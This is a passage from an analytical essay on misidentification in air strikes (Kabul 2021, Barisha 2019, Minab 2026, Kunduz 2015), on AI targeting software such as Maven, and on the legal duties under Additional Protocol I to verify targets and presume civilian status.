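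To find this in testing, the designer has to report the false-alarm rate separately for trucks inside and outside revetments, and has to test enough trucks inside them. A random sample of 1,000 trucks would include about 20 in revetments. Even if the system flagged none of those 20, the true rate could be as high as 14 percent. It takes about 300 trucks in revetments, with none flagged, to be reasonably sure the rate is below 1 percent.

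### A white car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a house in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US intelligence had warned that another attack might involve a white Corolla.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. Surveillance teams began following his car after it stopped at a building they linked to the Islamic State. They watched it for about eight hours and mistook containers that men were loading for explosives. The New York Times later reconstructed the day from security-camera footage and interviews with Ahmadi's colleagues and family. Ahmadi had been driving colleagues around and running errands for work, and the containers held water to take home.

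The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike. In November 2021 he reported that he had found no violation of the law of war and called the strike an honest mistake. He attributed it to errors in execution combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that a child was visible in the surveillance video two minutes before the launch, but the people watching had missed the child.

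People watched the video and drew the wrong conclusion. As far as the review and the press investigations show, recognition software played no part. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places this strike in a series of preventable errors that began before AI was an issue.

The reasoning can still be put in the same terms as the revetment. White Corollas are very common in Kabul. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 10,000 carried a bomb, that the bomber was certain to visit the suspect building, and that one in 1,000 of the others would stop there on an ordinary day. Then:

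posterior odds = 1:9,999 × 1,000 = about 1:10  
probability of a bomb = 9 percent

That justifies following the car, but not much more. The many observations over the next eight hours added very little evidence, because an aid worker also makes many stops and loads heavy containers. An analyst who already thinks the car carries a bomb will tend to see each stop as further support. If the Islamic State wasn't using the building, the stop there had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the car was no more suspicious than thousands of other white Corollas.

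### A van near a raid

A 2019 case did involve recognition software. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike near the compound, drawing on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought computer vision into US targeting. While most surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men, and a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right arm.

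The military and the survivor disagree about who was in the van. According to NPR (2023), General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said soon afterwards that the van had "displayed hostile intent" by coming toward the troops. Barakat told NPR that the three men were farm labourers going home from an olive press, and that the shortest route to his village ran through Barisha. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* reports that a 14-page military review upheld the original finding on the ground that the men had ignored warning shots fired seconds before the strike. The Pentagon later opened a second review but never released the results, according to Shabibi.

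If Barakat's account is right, the software still made no classification error, because it reported a vehicle and there was one. The error came when people inferred from the vehicle's position and direction of travel that it was a threat. Those were real evidence, since fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi would have used the same road. But so would anyone who lived further along it, and a driver who doesn't know about the raid has no reason to turn round. A few seconds is also very little time to understand a warning shot at night.

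The software contributed by drawing the commander's attention to a vehicle that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The attack followed so soon after the detection that there was hardly any time for the closer look that, in a search, keeps a false alarm from doing much harm.

### The school at Minab

The most thoroughly investigated recent case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children.

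Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation. The school building had once belonged to the base, and officers at US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The Washington Post (2026), the school had been walled off from the base since 2015.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building "was the intended point of impact", according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission ruled out both an errant missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026) adds that the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, with direct impacts on the centre of the school. Better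 aim would not have helped, because the people planning the strike had misidentified the building.

That idea came from its location. A person briefed on the first US assessment told CBS News that old intelligence had wrongly identified the area as still part of a military installation. As with the missile sites discussed earlier, a label for a site had become a label for an object. "Naval base" was true of the whole compound when someone recorded it, but the label stayed on one building after a wall had separated that building from the base and children had started using it.

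The newer evidence was easy to see. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that satellite images showed coloured walls as early as 2018, and that several images from the months before the strike showed playground markings. The school also had a website and an entry in a local business listing. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says that an intelligence analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

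### What software did at Minab

The US military used the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, throughout the campaign. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes which unit should strike each target. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

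Accounts differ about how much this mattered:

- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who attribute the strike to human error, and says that the early speculation about AI was wrong.
- EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target.
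- Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes the same Bloomberg investigation. Maven had reduced hours of vetting to minutes, and some staff at Central Command expected it to flag stale intelligence, which it did not do for Minab. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software to be at fault.
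- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to check old intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

The last two accounts conflict unless they describe different software or different kinds of warning. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, which might settle the matter. Earlier that month, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections.

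The label that falsely identified the school as a naval building came from a record that people had made and failed to correct. None of these accounts describes a recognizer misclassifying an image of the school. Software probably helped move the label from the database to a target list before anyone checked it. On the present evidence, it is therefore wrong to say that AI misidentified the school, but too strong to say that AI had nothing to do with the error.

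Speed matters even if every record is equally reliable. If one record in 1,000 wrongly describes a school as military, a staff that checks 50 targets a day will encounter such an error about once in three weeks and have time to look at the picture, while a staff that approves 1,000 in a day should expect one that day. At the same time, the military had fewer people whose job was to notice such errors. Erfan reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no official responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site.

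### How often the wrong target is the cause

Civilian deaths in air strikes have two main causes. In collateral damage, the attacker hits the intended military target and harms civilians nearby. In misidentification, the attacker mistakes civilians or a civilian object for a military target. Only misidentification is an error of recognition, so its share of the deaths is a rough upper limit on the harm that better recognition alone could prevent.

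Estimates of the share of civilian casualty incidents that involve misidentification vary widely. For *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, Azmat Khan of The New York Times (2021) compared the military's own assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria with what she found at the strike sites. The Pentagon's records cited misidentification in 4 percent of cases. At the sites Khan visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military, attributed roughly half of the incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification.

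Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the wars. Troops on the ground in Afghanistan often had to judge an approaching person or car within seconds, while many strikes in Iraq and Syria were against buildings in crowded cities, where collateral damage is a greater danger. But the difference between 4 and 17 percent comes largely from the method. A reviewer who watches the same video as the people who ordered the strike will often interpret it as they did, whereas a visitor to the site can find out from neighbours who lived in the house. If the military's count misses three quarters of such cases, a recognizer's designers can't use it to estimate how often a cue has misled people. The sites that journalists can reach are not a random sample, so the true share could be higher or lower than 17 percent.

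Khan's two figures also show that counting incidents understates the problem. An attacker who believes that a house full of civilians is full of fighters has no reason to wait until it is empty or to use a smaller bomb. Likewise, a planner who thought the school was a naval building had no reason to avoid striking it in the middle of a school morning.

It is unclear whether software has changed these rates. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the US military introduced it in December 2017. But the US government had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year, so the effect of the software is hard to separate from that of the rules.

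### When a place makes something a lawful target

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 52(2) sets two conditions for attacking an object. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

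An object's nature is what it is, so a missile launcher is a military objective even when parked. Its use is what somebody is doing with it now, and its purpose is what they intend to do with it later. A school can become a military objective through its use if soldiers set up a command post there, and it normally stops being one when they leave.

Among the grounds for treating an object as a military target, location sounds the most like a contextual cue, and it is easy to misread. The 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the examples of a bridge and of sites that an army must seize or keep from its enemy. A mountain pass may matter in the same way. The position of such objects contributes to the fighting. A bakery doesn't become a target by being next to a barracks, because its position there contributes nothing. Standing in a revetment doesn't make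 a truck a target either, although its use might if it carries ammunition.

Being near a target does matter under Article 57, which allows an attack on the barracks that may damage the bakery, unless the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. An attack on a base may therefore lawfully damage a civilian object beside it, but nobody may lawfully aim at that object. This distinction is decisive at Minab because the school was the point of aim.

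The phrase about circumstances at the time also applies to old labels. Just Security's legal analysis of the strike traces the Defense Intelligence Agency's label for the school to the period when the site was part of the base. That history mattered legally in 2026 only as a reason to find out what the building was now.

### Checking, and what to do with doubt

Article 57(2) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. What is feasible depends on the situation. A patrol under fire can't wait for another satellite image, but planners working through a list of fixed buildings usually can. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all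 feasible precautions. The age of the data makes this a strong argument, because a recent image, an internet search or the analyst's note would each have raised doubts about the target.

Under Article 52(3), if it is doubtful whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house or a school, is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 50(1) has a similar rule for people. The wording of Article 52(3) doesn't quite fit the launcher and the truck, where the doubt is about what the vehicle is and not how someone is using it. In that case, legal protection comes mainly from the attacker's duty to verify the target and from the Article 50(1) presumption, which covers the driver.

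The protocol has more than 170 parties, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not among them. The United States and Iran signed it but have not ratified it. It covers mainly wars between states, so it wouldn't have applied as a treaty to the Kabul strike even if the United States had ratified it. Many of its rules, including the duty to distinguish civilian objects from military ones, bind everyone as customary law. States disagree about how much of the rule on doubt is customary.

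The United States long rejected the presumption of civilian status in Article 52(3). After the 1991 Gulf War, the Defense Department told Congress that the article wrongly put the burden on the attacker, who often can't find out what a building is for, rather than on the defender, who knows. It added that war seldom allows the certainty the rule seems to demand. The department's *Law of War Manual* of 2015 denied that customary law contains such a presumption. Since the July 2023 revision, the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The standard is still good faith and the available information, and the manual sets no particular level of certainty.

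The ICRC asks more of attackers in its 1987 commentary, which says that even slight doubt obliges those planning an attack to seek further information and, if necessary, order more reconnaissance. Its later study of customary law does not require an attacker to abandon every doubtful target, but says that an attacker may not simply assume that a dubious target is lawful. The case for this view is that an attacker can often look again, while civilians inside a building can do very little about the attacker's ignorance. The American worry is also real, because an enemy who knows that slight doubt stops an attack has a strong incentive to create doubt by parking launchers beside houses.

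Neither reading of the law gives a recognizer's designer a numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether 85.8 percent removes the doubt. A commander who wants a threshold has to derive one from how serious each of the two errors would be. But under the rule with the laxer appearance test, only 49 percent of the reported vehicles are launchers. Such a report would be hard to accept as verification under either reading when a drone could fly over for a closer look.

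A targeting mistake may also be a crime. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. In the protocol, that term includes attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, so it can cover a precisely aimed missile. The finding is not binding, and a court would also have to consider what the people responsible knew. According to AP, the US administration has not directly accepted responsibility for the strike.

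### Surroundings as a reason not to attack

Despite these cases, targeting should still take surroundings into account. At Minab the planners relied on one piece of context, the old boundary of the base, and missed several better ones. From above, a two-storey school may look much like an office block on a naval base. The playground markings, painted walls and separate entrance distinguish it, and all of them are context for anyone labelling the building.

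Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 buildings on a target list are really schools, and that playground markings are visible at 60 percent of schools and 1 percent of military buildings. A check for markings would then stop about 16 attacks, 6 on schools and 10 on military buildings. An analyst could look at those 16 sites in an afternoon. The cue is strong, and when it misleads, the usual result is a delay.

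The check for civilian indicators would miss the other 4 schools. A missing playground is therefore very weak evidence that a building is military, and the software shouldn't present "no civilian indicators found" as clearance to attack. The painted walls, the playground and the football pitch aren't independent evidence, but this hardly matters for stopping an attack, because any one of them is enough to justify a second look.

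According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would send discrepancies to a person. Erfan reports that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. Such checks would be useful, but if CNN's sources are right that officials ignored the existing warnings, they may ignore new ones too. A warning that blocks the target until a named person has answered it would be harder to ignore.

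The US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows how such a check can fail. It killed at least 42 people, according to Crootof. The hospital belonged to Médecins Sans Frontières, which had given its coordinates to the US military, and it was on the no-strike list. According to the military's investigation, the crew of a gunship was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. Their coordinates directed the sensors to an open field, so they searched nearby for a large building that fitted a verbal description, and found the hospital. They had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list. Shortly before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list, but nobody there noticed the match. Recognition software had no part in this error either. A simple program that compared the coordinates with those on the list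 could have raised the alarm.

The crew also reported seeing no sign at night that the building was a hospital. Not seeing an emblem was weak evidence that it wasn't one, since markings can be hard to see in infrared, and the list was much more reliable. If a protected place's position is already known, a recognizer doesn't need to identify it from an image.

An enemy can also abuse this kind of context, by painting a playground on a barracks or storing rockets in a school. Under the law, a school loses its protection while an armed force is using it for military action, and a hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to harm the opposing side, normally only after a warning has been ignored. So if a system detects a playground at a target, it should refer the target to a person for review, not remove it from the list permanently. The delay can be dangerous. The officers who watched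 the white Corolla believed they were preventing a second bombing at a crowded airport, and if they had been right, many people could have died while they waited.

These checks also complicate the advice to hide a vehicle's surroundings from the recognizer. Masking keeps the recognizer from mistaking a truck for a launcher because it is parked in a revetment, but it also hides any children beside the truck. Even when the vehicle is a launcher, Article 57 requires the attacker to weigh the likely harm to people nearby, which nobody can judge from a picture of the vehicle alone. A strike therefore needs a second examination of the whole scene, by a person or by software trained to find people, homes, schools and hospitals. The findings should be used only as reasons against the attack.
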